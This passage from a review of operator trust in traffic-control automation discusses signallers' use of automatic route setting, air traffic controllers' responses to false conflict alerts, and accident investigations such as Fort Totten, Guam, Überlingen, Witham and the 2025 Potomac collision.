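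Balfe also interviewed eight working signallers and two experts who used to be signallers. They described several ways of taking over part of the software's job. A signaller can remove one train from the software's control, set a route before the software does, switch it off in one area of the workstation, or hold it back by placing a reminder on a signal. Signallers rarely switch the software off altogether, and mostly do so in extreme disruption.

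Several signallers said that during a disruption they take control near the problem and leave the software to run trains elsewhere, as signallers in the simulator experiment did. One called this the software's most important function. Another disagreed because delays spread at his workstation, and he said that relying on the software in the next area would "totally crucify you". Whether partial reliance is well calibrated therefore depends on the layout of the railway as well as on the software.

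Signallers could also explain some of the failures. If a train has broken down or the line ahead of it is occupied, the software may still give it priority, because it has no information that the train cannot move. Other trains then wait at red signals, and no message identifies the train holding them up. In one of the recordings, a signaller worked out which train was stuck and removed it from the software's control so that the others could go. The software may also give a slow freight train more priority the later it runs, until express trains have to brake for it.

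Out-of-date timetable data causes similar trouble. Planners often leave engineering work out of the data. When one signaller sent a train around a closed section, the software dropped the train because its timetable ran through the closure. The software has contingency plans for such days, which can redirect all the trains in an area. But no signaller seems to have used one, because real disruptions rarely match the plans and nobody has time to look them up.

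Signallers most often controlled the software with reminders. Their distrust of its decisions has led them to weaken a separate safeguard, because reminders are also used to protect people working on the track. A signaller who uses them all day to hold trains back gets used to removing them, and under pressure he might remove one that is protecting track workers. One signaller and both experts objected to the practice for this kind of reason.

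The extra work also comes when signallers are already busy. One said that at these times he had to place reminders everywhere to stop the software from acting, then override them to let trains through, which took as much effort as working by hand. In the simulator experiment, automatic route setting still reduced workload after the platform closed, but that disruption was confined to one place.

### How signallers learn what the software will do

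Signallers receive little formal training in how the software works. Their nine-week initial course did not cover it, and those who transferred to a centre that used it had to learn the workstations without using it. They learned about it mostly from colleagues and experience. All the signallers Balfe asked could explain that it matches trains to the timetable. Few could say how it chooses between trains that need the same junction, and one said it still surprised him after 17 years.

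Signallers can query the software's next action, but it recalculates every ten seconds and may act differently a moment later. One signaller had learned to trust its reports that it was holding a train until a certain time, but not its reports that it was giving priority to another train. He had calibrated his trust in the software's explanations, rather than its decisions, by noticing which explanations turned out to be wrong.

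The strongest praise came from a signaller at a centre with a simpler version of the software. Nobody had paid to program the junctions there, so the software followed the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts. He called it excellent and very predictable, but he had recently mistaken a correct decision for an error because he had not noticed a timetable change. One signaller's view is slight evidence, but it fits the simulator result in which fixed auto-routes did nearly as well as the more sophisticated software.

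Signallers can learn about the software from experience only if they leave it on. Signallers at Edinburgh at first preferred to work without it, but managers insisted that they use it. They gradually became better at working with it and came to prefer it. But the programming and timetable data also improved over the same period, so the signallers may have been responding to better software.

### Trust questionnaires for air traffic controllers

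*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003) reviewed trust research for EUROCONTROL and plotted trust against the automation's reliability to show overtrust and undertrust. A questionnaire measures only trust, so this comparison also requires data on reliability.

In a companion volume, *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) developed the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), a questionnaire for use in simulations. Before and after a day's simulation, controllers mark their overall trust on a line from 0 to 100 percent. They also rate each tool from −5 to +5 on reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness. The item on faith reads, "How much do you believe the system in unknown situations?"

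EUROCONTROL tried the SATI questionnaire in late 2000 with four controllers in one simulation and 20 in another. The controllers could complete it, and the second group's trust scores were low after a week of technical faults in the simulator, which suggests that SATI can register serious unreliability. Two former controllers then reviewed each item. They wanted the faith item removed because controllers could not know how a tool would perform in an unknown situation. They also thought reliability and robustness were almost the same.

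The proposed revision adds usefulness and ease of use but omits faith and robustness, the only items about unfamiliar situations and recovery from errors. It is easier to answer, but a controller could give the highest score to a tool that works very well on ordinary days and is useless in a storm. Goillau and colleagues had not tested the revision when they published it, nor had they compared scores from any version with how controllers used the tools. They recommended that comparison as the next step.

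Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) published a general scale of 12 statements, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Goillau and colleagues preferred another model, partly because they thought that such emotional wording could influence the answers. In *Adapting a Human* (2014), the NASA researchers Mercer, Hunt and Martin adapted the scale to air traffic control, keeping seven items for one simulation and eight for another. The participants were retired controllers, and the first simulation had only four. The researchers report high inter-item reliability, meaning that people who gave a high rating on one item tended to do so on the others. This suggests that the items measure the same thing, but it doesn't show that they measure trust.

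Mercer and colleagues wanted to measure controllers' underlying attitude, so they looked for a scale that would not react strongly to temporary inaccuracies such as a wrong wind forecast. Such a scale may be useful for comparing tools, but it is badly suited to studying abnormal situations, where researchers need to know whether trust falls when the automation temporarily gets worse.

Hunt concluded from the same NASA work that controllers' trust was distinct from their reliance. The choice of scale also weakens this conclusion, because a scale chosen for its steadiness would tend to show a distinction even if controllers' trust closely followed their reliance from moment to moment.

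### What controllers say they want

In discussions during the SATI trials, controllers objected to the central question. They said they either trusted a tool or did not, and that a trust level of 57 percent meant nothing to them. Their confidence, however, varied by degree. In a follow-up questionnaire, 78 percent agreed with the yes-or-no view of trust, and 78 percent said they had various degrees of confidence in automation.

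Goillau and colleagues say that this directly contradicts most earlier research. The disagreement may be largely about words, because in Gao and Lee's model a graded preference also turns into a yes-or-no choice when it crosses a threshold. The scores are still hard to interpret, since a controller who marks 100 percent for trust may mean only "I would use it". Translation adds to the difficulty because the French word *confiance*, for example, can mean either trust or confidence.

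Controllers set extremely high standards when asked for numbers. Those who named a minimum reliability put it between 99.95 and 100 percent. The failure rates they called acceptable were zero, one a year, or one in 100,000 interactions. These answers are hard to reconcile. A controller who used a tool 200 times a shift for 200 shifts a year would see 20 failures a year at 99.95 percent reliability, but only one every two and a half years at a failure rate of one in 100,000.

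The numbers probably reflect how serious a failure would be rather than a limit that controllers apply in practice. The two former controllers thought it impossible to say what failure rate would be acceptable, because naming one would mean endorsing a system that might fail. Neville Moray, who reviewed the work, suggested asking controllers how many failures they had experienced in the past month.

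The kind of failure mattered more to controllers than the number of failures. They said they would forgive a tool for missing a complicated conflict but would lose trust in it after one missed head-on conflict. This is a sensible way to learn, because failure in an easy case is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the tool's method. The delta rule cannot represent this because it treats all failures alike. Another comment was that trust, once earned, returns to its previous level immediately after an error because all systems fail sometimes. That resembles the "if it ain't broke" pattern that Strickland and colleagues thought experts might follow.

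Controllers wanted tools that were stable, accurate, simple and quick to respond, and some valued a display of the software's confidence in its answers. False alarms annoyed them, though less than missed conflicts. They needed to know when the system was wrong, because otherwise they would have to spend time checking it on top of their own job. The former controllers said they could work around equipment that failed obviously, but considered a hidden fault far more dangerous.

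### Where answers and actions part

Sometimes what operators say matches what they do. Signallers told Balfe they would be happy to leave the software alone for two to five minutes, and the longest absence in the 24 sessions was just under three. More often, the interviews reveal causes that an observer could not have seen. For instance, a signaller who switches the software off may distrust it or just be bored. One said he sometimes worked everything by hand at weekends, when traffic was light.

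A signaller may leave the software on to avoid blame. The railway attributes each delay to whoever caused it, and one signaller said that if he stopped the software from making a "stupid move", he would be blamed for the delay. A count of interventions would make him look as if he trusted the software. Conversely, the only signaller in the study who worked without route setting did not disagree with the statement that he personally preferred to use it.

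It can also be reasonable for operators to regularly use a system they trust little. The signallers' overall trust in the software was neutral on average, yet all but one used it, trusting the interlocking to block anything unsafe. A controller who had the same neutral trust in a conflict alert and relied on it as heavily would be taking a much greater risk.

Controllers may have legal reasons to choose their answers carefully. One told Goillau and colleagues that after a near-accident a judge would ask why controllers had relied on a tool they did not trust. Controllers who doubt a tool they have to use can either object formally or report trusting it, and they are more tempted to report trust when the questionnaire carries their name, as SATI does. Observation avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether controllers rely on a tool willingly or because the job requires it.

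No comparable study of road control room staff appears to exist, and nobody seems to have repeated this work with the tools that controllers and signallers received in 2025 and 2026. Road operators would make a useful comparison because they can often check an alarm against a camera within seconds, so they should learn far more often than signallers or controllers whether their software was right. If feedback calibrates trust, their trust should be better calibrated.

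## Records of real alerts and how operators responded

Traffic control systems log their alerts, and radar and voice recordings show what happened next, so researchers can study how operators respond on ordinary shifts, outside experiments. These records are most relevant to the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alerts make people respond late, or not at all, to true ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several studies from other settings in which frequent false alarms lowered trust, slowed reactions or made people less inclined to respond. The best-known study of real conflict alerts found no cry-wolf effect.

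### Conflict alerts at five US centers

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, it recorded whether the alert was true or false, whether an aircraft changed its trajectory (which counted as a response), how long the controller took to respond, and whether the two aircraft lost separation. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or late responses to true alerts, and no more losses of separation.

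The team's journal article, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), has slightly different totals: 495 alerts, 45 percent of them false, with a range of 28 to 58 percent across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts. Well-calibrated compliance would produce the same pattern, because controllers who answered every true alert and no false ones would leave 28 percent of alerts unanswered at the center with the lowest share of false alerts and 58 percent at the center with the highest.

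Analysts struggle to tell from a radar track whether an alert was true, because if the controller turned the aircraft, they have to judge where it would otherwise have gone. They also struggle to tell how the controller responded. A turn after an alert may have been part of the normal route, and a controller who checked an alert and rightly did nothing leaves the same track as one who never noticed it.

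The test is also weak because it covers only five centers. If the 495 alerts were evenly divided among them, the center with the fewest false alerts had about 71 true ones and the center with the most had about 42. If controllers failed to answer 5 percent of true alerts at the first center and 15 percent at the second, a comparison of the two would miss that threefold difference more often than not. No center had a false alert rate near zero or above 58 percent, so the study also cannot show how controllers behave when nine alerts in ten are false.

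Controllers often changed an aircraft's trajectory before the alert sounded, which further complicates the result. Wickens and colleagues call this desirable, and it is good for safety, but when a controller has already acted, their behavior doesn't show whether they would have believed the alert. If controllers had anticipated two thirds of the 42 true alerts at the worst center, only 14 would remain to test for a cry-wolf effect.

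False alerts might even encourage anticipation, because a controller who no longer relies on the software has more reason to scan the traffic. Ruskin and colleagues note in a literature review that Wickens's team thought false alarms might sometimes improve controllers' situational awareness. If so, false alerts could lower trust and reliance without making responses worse. The radar data cannot show whether this happens, because they include no measure of trust.

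### Why controllers leave alerts unanswered

An earlier FAA study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), used voice recordings to analyze responses to 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings, which sound when an aircraft may fly too low over terrain or an obstacle. The alerts came from five en route centers and a larger number of approach facilities and towers.

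Analysts listened to the radio and telephone recordings from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after. They counted a response if the controller said anything to a pilot or another controller that addressed the situation, so a traffic advisory, which tells a pilot about a nearby aircraft, counted even if the controller ordered no turn. Among aircraft in conflict alerts that received a response, more than 90 percent received an advisory or a more formal safety alert, but only about a third received an instruction. A study that counted only trajectory changes would record many of these responses as failures to respond.

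| Alerts that drew a response | En route | Near airports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict alerts | 87 of 231 (38%) | 209 of 376 (56%) |
| Safe altitude warnings | 4 of 46 (9%) | 52 of 132 (39%) |

Controllers responded to 352 of the 785 alerts, or 45 percent. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a breach of the separation rules. The earlier estimate of how many US alerts needed no intervention probably comes from the conflict alerts in this table. The figures show only how many alerts received no response, so the claim that they needed none is an inference from the absence of errors.

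Controllers had many reasons other than distrust for staying silent after an alert. About half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts were on special flights, such as military exercises or training flights, whose movements controllers had often agreed on in advance. Some pilots were still talking to the previous controller or had already switched to the next one. Many alerts were also too short to answer. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to recognize a problem, discuss it and change the aircraft's path. Of the en route conflict alerts, 31 percent lasted only one radar update, which is 12 seconds or less.

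Of the 394 aircraft that received a response from controllers, 67 percent received it before the alert. When the first response came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for an advisory and 88 seconds for an instruction. A cry-wolf effect could explain these delays, but the data fit equally well with Allendoerfer and colleagues' suggestion that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. The first response after the alert was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict in only three cases, with a median delay of four seconds.

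The researchers estimate that as many as 87 percent of en route conflict alerts, and 81 percent of those near airports, were of no use to controllers. For en route alerts, they appear to have added the 62 percent that controllers did not respond to and the two thirds of the remaining 38 percent that controllers had anticipated. These estimates are best treated as upper limits, because an alert counts as useless even if the controller overlooked a real danger and the aircraft happened to miss each other. The researchers also mostly chose the sectors and hours with the most alerts, where the share of useless ones may be unusually high.

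They conclude that the FAA should make reducing such alerts a top priority, because these alerts erode trust and make controllers less sensitive to real danger. They acknowledge that their data do not show this effect, which they infer from studies in other fields. They also argue that conflict alerts fall far short of 70 percent reliability, the level below which an aid is supposedly worse than none. That comparison is doubtful, because studies of reliability usually define it as the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, not the share of its alerts that are true.

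Wickens commented on the FAA's data analysis, yet his own team concluded that the alert software needed no substantial change. Much of this disagreement is about how much weight to give rare failures. The FAA commissioned its study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. A sample of ordinary alerts is unlikely to contain such a case. The FAA researchers found no operational errors after 1,573 conflict alerts, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500. The Atlanta en route center alone averaged about 350 conflict alerts an hour during its busiest two hours of each day. Controllers could therefore respond well to nearly every true alert and still ignore enough of them to cause accidents.

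### Two true alerts in eleven months

The false alert rate was far higher in West African upper airspace. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied all 315 short-term conflict alerts that one system logged from January to November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed each alert and classed only two as true. An alert counted as true if it involved at least two aircraft that were closer together than both the vertical and horizontal separation minimums.

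The false alert rate was therefore 313 out of 315, or 99.4 percent. The paper gives it as 99.9 percent in one place and 99.99 percent in others. The difference matters because at 99.99 percent only one alert in 10,000 would be true, whereas the counts give about one in 158.

Most of the false alerts occurred when the system failed to match an aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft itself broadcast. The system then showed one aircraft as two tracks at the same height with no distance between them, and raised an alert. In 229 cases the alert involved only one real aircraft, and in 29 it involved none. The other 57 involved two aircraft, and 55 of those pairs were safely separated. The paper first attributes these 55 alerts to the system's configuration, then to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace. It doesn't give the number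 of cases for each cause.

A controller could therefore learn a lot from the display about whether an alert was true. Of all the alerts, 0.6 percent were true, compared with 3.5 percent of those involving two aircraft. The vertical distance was under 1,000 feet in only five cases, so if both true alerts were among them, as the definition suggests, 40 percent of that group were true. A controller who glanced at the callsigns and heights could dismiss nearly all the false alerts without ignoring either of the true ones. The expert reviewers had time to make these checks, but a busy controller might not.

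The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said false alerts increased their workload, ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the situation, and three reported no effect. (The paper lists five women and 19 men, a total of 24, but its percentages fit 21 men.) The questions were yes-or-no, so the answers do not show how large the effects were. The system logged about one alert a day for the whole airspace, and fewer alerts in 11 months than Atlanta averaged in one busy hour. The total extra work must therefore have been small, although one false alert could be a serious distraction at a busy moment.

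Seven of the 26 controllers said they usually inhibited false alerts, and the other 19 said they analyzed them before acknowledging them. Diack and colleagues treat inhibition as a sign that false alarms lead controllers to dismiss alerts. However, the question was only about false alerts. Switching one off after recognizing a duplicate track is a good decision, but doing so without looking is a serious risk, and the survey doesn't show which of these the controllers did. The log doesn't show this either, and its two true alerts are too few to estimate how often controllers would miss one, even if they had answered both promptly.

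Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers stayed safe partly by using other, more accurate alerts, such as one that predicts conflicts from flight plans. This would require controllers to distrust one alert without distrusting the rest. In the pasteurisation experiments, people did distrust one automatic controller without distrusting another. But Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control Phase 2*, describe later experiments in which errors by one aid quickly reduced trust in others that worked perfectly. The West African system has more than 11 kinds of alarm, so it would be a good place to find out which happens in practice, but the survey did not cover this question.

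### Stopped vehicles on England's motorways

On some English motorways, the hard shoulder is now a permanent traffic lane, so a vehicle that breaks down may have to stop in the path of traffic. National Highways, which runs these roads, uses radar to detect stopped vehicles and alert control room staff. It set itself three requirements for the system, listed in a letter from the head of its regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (Larkinson, 2023, *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*). The regulator reported in December 2022 that the system was falling short. TransportXtra gives the regional figures from that assessment, and the regulator later published results from three stretches of motorway after a software fix.

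| | Requirement | Regions in 2022 | Three schemes after the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 59.6–79.6% | 91–97% |
| Alerts that were false | At most 15% | 63.8–83.5% | 1–10% |
| Average time to detect | Under 20 seconds | Not given | 5.8–9.7 seconds |

In 2022, operators received about two to five false alerts for every true one, and the radar missed between a fifth and two fifths of stopped vehicles. Operators therefore had reason to doubt the alerts, and also not to assume the road was clear when there was no alert.

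The improvement is probably real but smaller than the table suggests, because National Highways also changed its testing method. Its chief executive advised "significant caution" in comparing the results with earlier ones, according to Highways Magazine. The regulator later applied both the old and new methods to data from before and after the fix, and both showed an improvement (Highways Magazine, *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable*). But one installation in four failed the core requirements when retested, and the worst detected only 66 percent of stopped vehicles (Highways Magazine). In the following year's tests, which roadworks limited to 12 locations, a third fell below the minimum detection rate (Ames, 2025, *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests*).

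Much less is known about what operators did with the alerts. The regulator warned in 2022 that false alerts created extra work, could reduce operators' confidence and might eventually lead them to miss real ones. This was a prediction, not a finding about operators' behavior. In the year to August 2023, help took less than ten minutes to arrive on average in four of National Highways' six regions. But that time includes the drive to the vehicle, so it would be hard to tell whether a delay came from an operator checking an alert or a patrol stuck in traffic.

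The software fix created a natural experiment that could answer the question. If false alerts had made operators slow to respond, they should have begun opening the camera view sooner once most alerts were true. This might have taken weeks, since operators would first have had to notice the improvement. Researchers could test this with control room logs if the logs record when each alert appeared and when the operator first acted on it, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of response times before and after the fix.

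Drivers may be more vulnerable to a cry-wolf effect than operators. An alert automatically puts a "Report of Obstruction" message on signs that drivers pass before reaching the vehicle. Drivers cannot see the road a mile ahead or check a camera as operators can, so those who slow down for several messages and find nothing learn only that the signs are often wrong.

### When to expect a cry-wolf effect

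This contrast between operators and drivers suggests that people generally judge an alert by how often such alerts have been true and by what they can see of the hazard. The better they can see the hazard, the less the accuracy of past alerts should matter.

The rates from Wickens's five centers illustrate this. At the center with the fewest false alerts, 72 percent of alerts were true, and at the center with the most, 42 percent were. If a controller sees a pattern on the display that is 50 times as common in true alerts as in false ones, the chance that the alert is true rises to 99 percent at the first center and 97 percent at the second. Controllers at both should then act at once, and their different histories of false alerts should make almost no difference. If the display gives no clue, the chances stay at 72 and 42 percent, and controllers at the second center have much more reason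 to hesitate.

Wickens and colleagues found that when the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers relied more on the alerting system (they were less likely to act before an alert) but complied with it less (they were less likely to act on the alert). The lower compliance is worrying because alerts are most useful for these conflicts. It does not by itself demonstrate a cry-wolf effect, since controllers might hesitate over a difficult conflict even if the software had never given a false alert. To demonstrate one, researchers would need to show that compliance with alerts for these conflicts was lowest at the centers with the most false alerts, but dividing the 495 alerts by center and difficulty would leave very few in each group.

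Evidence from other fields also broadly fits the rule. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a deteriorating patient, and sometimes disabled them. A nurse at the other end of a ward cannot see a patient's heart rate and has to interrupt other work to check it. Drivers can usually see the road just ahead, and the results for collision warnings in cars are more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers comply less, and others in which the false alarm rate made little difference to compliance. These comparisons are only suggestive, because hospitals and cars differ in many other ways.

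False alerts can also be worth tolerating. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports an aviation experiment in which a system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. The paper concludes that higher false alarm rates can be justified because systems prone to misses appear to harm performance. Designers who raise the alert threshold to remove false alerts risk leaving operators without warning of real problems.

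Incident reports could show how operators experience particular false alerts, but not how often a cry-wolf effect occurs. Ruskin and colleagues interviewed former controllers and analyzed 370 relevant reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, covering 2015 to 2020, or about 62 a year for the whole country. Reporting is voluntary, and pilots and controllers rarely have a reason to describe an alert they handled normally. A controller's report of ignoring a true alert after many false ones would show that this can happen, but nobody knows how many similar alerts other controllers answered.

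The records suggest that a false alert rate of about half does not cause a large cry-wolf effect where controllers can see a conflict for themselves. Disruption can make this harder. In a storm, for example, aircraft leave their usual paths and controllers have less time to study each pair. If a look at the display provides evidence of only two to one instead of 50 to one, the chance that an alert is true is 84 percent at the center with the fewest false alerts and 59 percent at the center with the most. A history of false alerts that hardly mattered on a quiet day could then determine whether a controller acts immediately or waits for another radar update.

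## Accident and failure investigations

Accident investigators work backwards from rare cases that ended badly, often using radar, voice and data recordings to reconstruct events to the second. They cannot measure an operator's trust afterwards, but we can ask whether an operator with perfectly calibrated trust would have acted differently. If not, the cause was something else, such as missing information, excessive workload, or a decision that somebody outside the control room made years earlier.

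### An undetected train at Fort Totten

The Washington Metro locates its trains with track circuits, each of which sends an electrical signal through a length of rail. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, so the control system treats a lost signal as a train and tells any train behind to slow down or stop. On June 22, 2009, a circuit near Fort Totten station failed to detect a stopped train. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), modules in the circuit were producing a spurious signal that mimicked the real one, so the system treated the track as empty.

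Train 214 entered this stretch shortly before 5 p.m. and received a speed command of zero. Its operator, who was driving manually, attributed the command to another train at the platform ahead and expected to move as soon as it left. Train 112 was following under automatic control. When its own speed command fell to zero at 4:56:41, its operator told passengers that there was a train ahead and that they would be moving shortly. Thirty-nine seconds later, the command returned to 55 mph and the train accelerated. It hit train 214 about 48 seconds later. Investigators found the operator's emergency brake button pressed. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of train 112.

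Both operators seem to have interpreted the automation's speed commands based on experience. A command of zero normally means there is a train ahead, and a return to full speed normally means that train has gone.

Controllers at the Metro's operations control center watched displays that marked each track circuit as occupied or clear. Errors were common enough to have names. An "always-reporting block" shows a train on empty track, and a "non-reporting block" shows occupied track as clear. The NTSB's report includes an example screen of the line near Fort Totten with two always-reporting blocks. On the day of the collision, the Red Line controller first noticed that the electric rail had lost power. He called train 112, which was still on his display, and got no answer. Then he heard the operator of train 214 reporting a collision.

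The board excused the controllers for not intervening, citing the design of the information system and the high number of track circuit alarms it routinely generated, according to findings reproduced on a railway forum in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*. The evidence for a cry-wolf effect is thin, although the frequent alarms suggest one. Once the system had cleared train 112 to accelerate, a controller had 48 seconds to pick out one faulty circuit from the others, realise that a train was on it and reach the right operator by radio. Even a controller who took every alarm seriously would probably have failed. The controllers lacked a display that distinguished dangerous faults from routine nuisance alarms.

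The harm from frequent malfunctions probably built up over years. In 2005 the same kind of fault had caused two near-collisions near Rosslyn station, and archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been faulty since at least 1988. In response, the transit authority devised a better test that would have caught the Fort Totten fault, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 knew of it. The board named the failure to make this test routine as a probable cause, along with the faulty modules. It also concluded that managers had given train control malfunctions a low priority, and that this had probably influenced the inadequate response of technicians, controllers and train operators to such faults. If there was overtrust, it was mainly on the part of the organisation, which continued to trust the system after earlier incidents had shown that it could fail to detect trains.

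### An altitude warning switched off at Guam

The authorities at Guam dealt with frequent false alerts differently, by removing them. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into Nimitz Hill while approaching the island's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The part of the landing system that guides aircraft down at the right angle was out of service, so the crew had to manage their own descent. The FAA's radar facility had software to warn controllers when an aircraft was flying too low, but it gave no warning.

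*Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the NTSB's investigation, explains why. In March 1993, staff at Guam prepared new settings that limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. That ring makes up less than 4 percent of the area within 55 miles and is far from any aircraft about to land. The exhibit describes the change as intentional and meant to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts.

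This solution is riskier than letting controllers learn to doubt the alert. A controller who has heard many nuisance alerts can still look at the display and recognise that the next one is different, as controllers at the five US en route centers seem to have done, but a controller whose alert is off gets no warning to assess. The alert at Guam was also silent for more than four years. To discover the change by experience, a controller would have had to notice both that an aircraft was flying too low and that no warning followed.

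Perfectly calibrated trust might have helped here, because controllers who knew that the warning was off would have had more reason to watch each arrival's altitude. But this would have changed the outcome only if they had been relying on the warning and had time to watch. The crash does not establish either. In a safety recommendation letter, the NTSB (2000) put the flight crew's errors first. The contributing factors it listed were the captain's fatigue, the airline's training, and the FAA's intentional inhibition of the warning and inadequate management of the system.

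Early accounts were less accurate. FlightGlobal described the problem as a software error, and reported investigators' view that the faulty warning had not caused the crash but that a working one could have helped prevent it. Better testing can find software errors, but because someone had decided to switch off the warning, the FAA also needed to control who could switch off an alert, for what reason, and whom they had to tell. An inspection of 191 such warning systems in the United States did find software faults at three airports.

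### One controller and two workstations at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. The Zurich control centre, run by the Swiss company Skyguide, was controlling both aircraft.

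The centre's radar was in a fallback mode. According to the accident database Aviation Safety Network, the main radar computer was unavailable, so the system could not automatically match radar targets with flights. The visual conflict alert did not appear on the display. To compensate, the centre had raised the minimum separation from five nautical miles to seven. If two airliners are flying head-on at 450 knots each, the extra two miles give a controller at most about eight more seconds, much less than a conflict alert can give.

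When traffic eased, one of the two controllers went to rest. The other was then solely responsible for all the traffic, working at two adjacent workstations with different radio frequencies, one for the upper airspace and the other for approaches to Friedrichshafen airport.

The controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to about 35,000 feet. He evidently believed this would separate the aircraft. By then, though, the onboard collision avoidance systems were computing their own solution, in which the Tupolev would climb and the Boeing would descend. Learmount, reporting on the investigation for FlightGlobal, explains that the Tupolev's crew had already started down when they received their system's order to climb. The controller repeated his instruction seven seconds later, which may have confirmed their decision to keep descending. The Boeing's crew followed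 their own system and descended too.

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller rather than their collision avoidance system, but this is weak evidence of how much they trusted either. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that they had already begun one manoeuvre when the system ordered the opposite, and that international rules on how to respond were ambiguous. The BFU's final report criticised Skyguide more widely than any other party, and the company accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

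If the controller did not know that the visual alert was off, an empty display could have falsely reassured him. If he did know, calibrated trust would have required him to scan the traffic more often, but knowing about the failure would not have given him time to do so while he was moving between two screens and two frequencies. The arrangement that night removed both the alert and the second controller, so correcting the controller's trust would have solved at most half of the problem.

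### A setting with a side effect at Witham

At 5:37 p.m. on January 24, 2013, a train travelling at almost 100 mph struck and killed a cyclist at Motts Lane, a footpath and bridleway crossing near Witham in Essex. The crossing's warning lights were red and its alarm was sounding. *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing* (2014), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concludes that the cyclist did not realise how close the train was, probably because its headlight was hard to pick out among the lights of Witham station, about 700 metres away.

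A cyclist used the Motts Lane crossing despite a correct warning that a train was coming. Users had seen the lights stay red for long periods. Network Rail's *Motts Lane design integration* (2016), a presentation by the company that runs the tracks, describes these periods as apparently erratic and attributes a general increase in misuse of the crossing to them. This is close to a cry-wolf effect, but among the public rather than in the control room. The lights were not exactly false, but they were no longer a useful guide to when a train would arrive.

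The way signallers in London set routes partly caused the long waits. At a crossing just beyond a station, the right time to start the warning depends on whether the next train will stop at the station. A train passing through at 100 mph covers 700 metres in about 16 seconds, so the warning must start before the train reaches the platform. If the train is going to stop, the warning can start later. Both the automatic route setting and the manual controls could treat a train as stopping or non-stopping. If a train treated as non-stopping then waits at the platform for a minute, the crossing lights can stay red for an extra minute.

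RAIB's *Report 01/2014 Motts Lane* (2014) attributes the long red periods to deficiencies in the design of the signalling and to staff not using it as its designers intended. RAIB's later summary of its recommendations, *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex*, refers to "indiscriminate use of the non-stopping setting" at the Liverpool Street control centre. Using the setting for every train suggests that signallers did not know, or had forgotten, how it affected the lights. They could easily have gone on for years without finding out, because every train still got its route and nobody in London could see who was waiting at a footpath crossing in Essex.

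A signaller could have known exactly how reliably the software chose the right train at a junction without knowing that one of its options lengthened a warning elsewhere. This is a failure of understanding more than of trust, and it fits Balfe's finding that signallers learn about route setting mostly from colleagues and experience. Signallers who learn this way can pick up their colleagues' mistakes as well as their skills.

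Better information for signallers would have solved only part of the problem. Network Rail found that the automatic and manual versions of the stopping control conflicted. A signaller who had learned exactly how one version worked might therefore have been wrong about the other. The rail regulator's follow-up, ORR (2017), records the conclusion that the risk came from a failure to integrate the design of the different systems.

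### The conflict alert over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided just before the jet was due to land at Reagan National. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. One controller in the tower was handling both the airliners and the helicopters. After the helicopter's instructor pilot reported having the jet in sight, the controller made the helicopter's crew responsible for staying clear of it, a procedure called visual separation. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) concludes that the pilot had probably identified the wrong lights. Five airliners were approaching in the dark, and the radio had cut out the word "circling", which indicated that this jet was heading for a different runway.

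| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 117 | Controller tells the helicopter about the jet; the pilot reports it in sight, and the controller approves visual separation |
| 26 | Conflict alert starts |
| 20 | Controller asks whether the helicopter has the jet in sight |
| 17 | Controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet; a brief transmission from the helicopter blocks the instruction |
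| 15 | Pilot again reports an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| 5 | Another airliner calls, and the controller turns to it |

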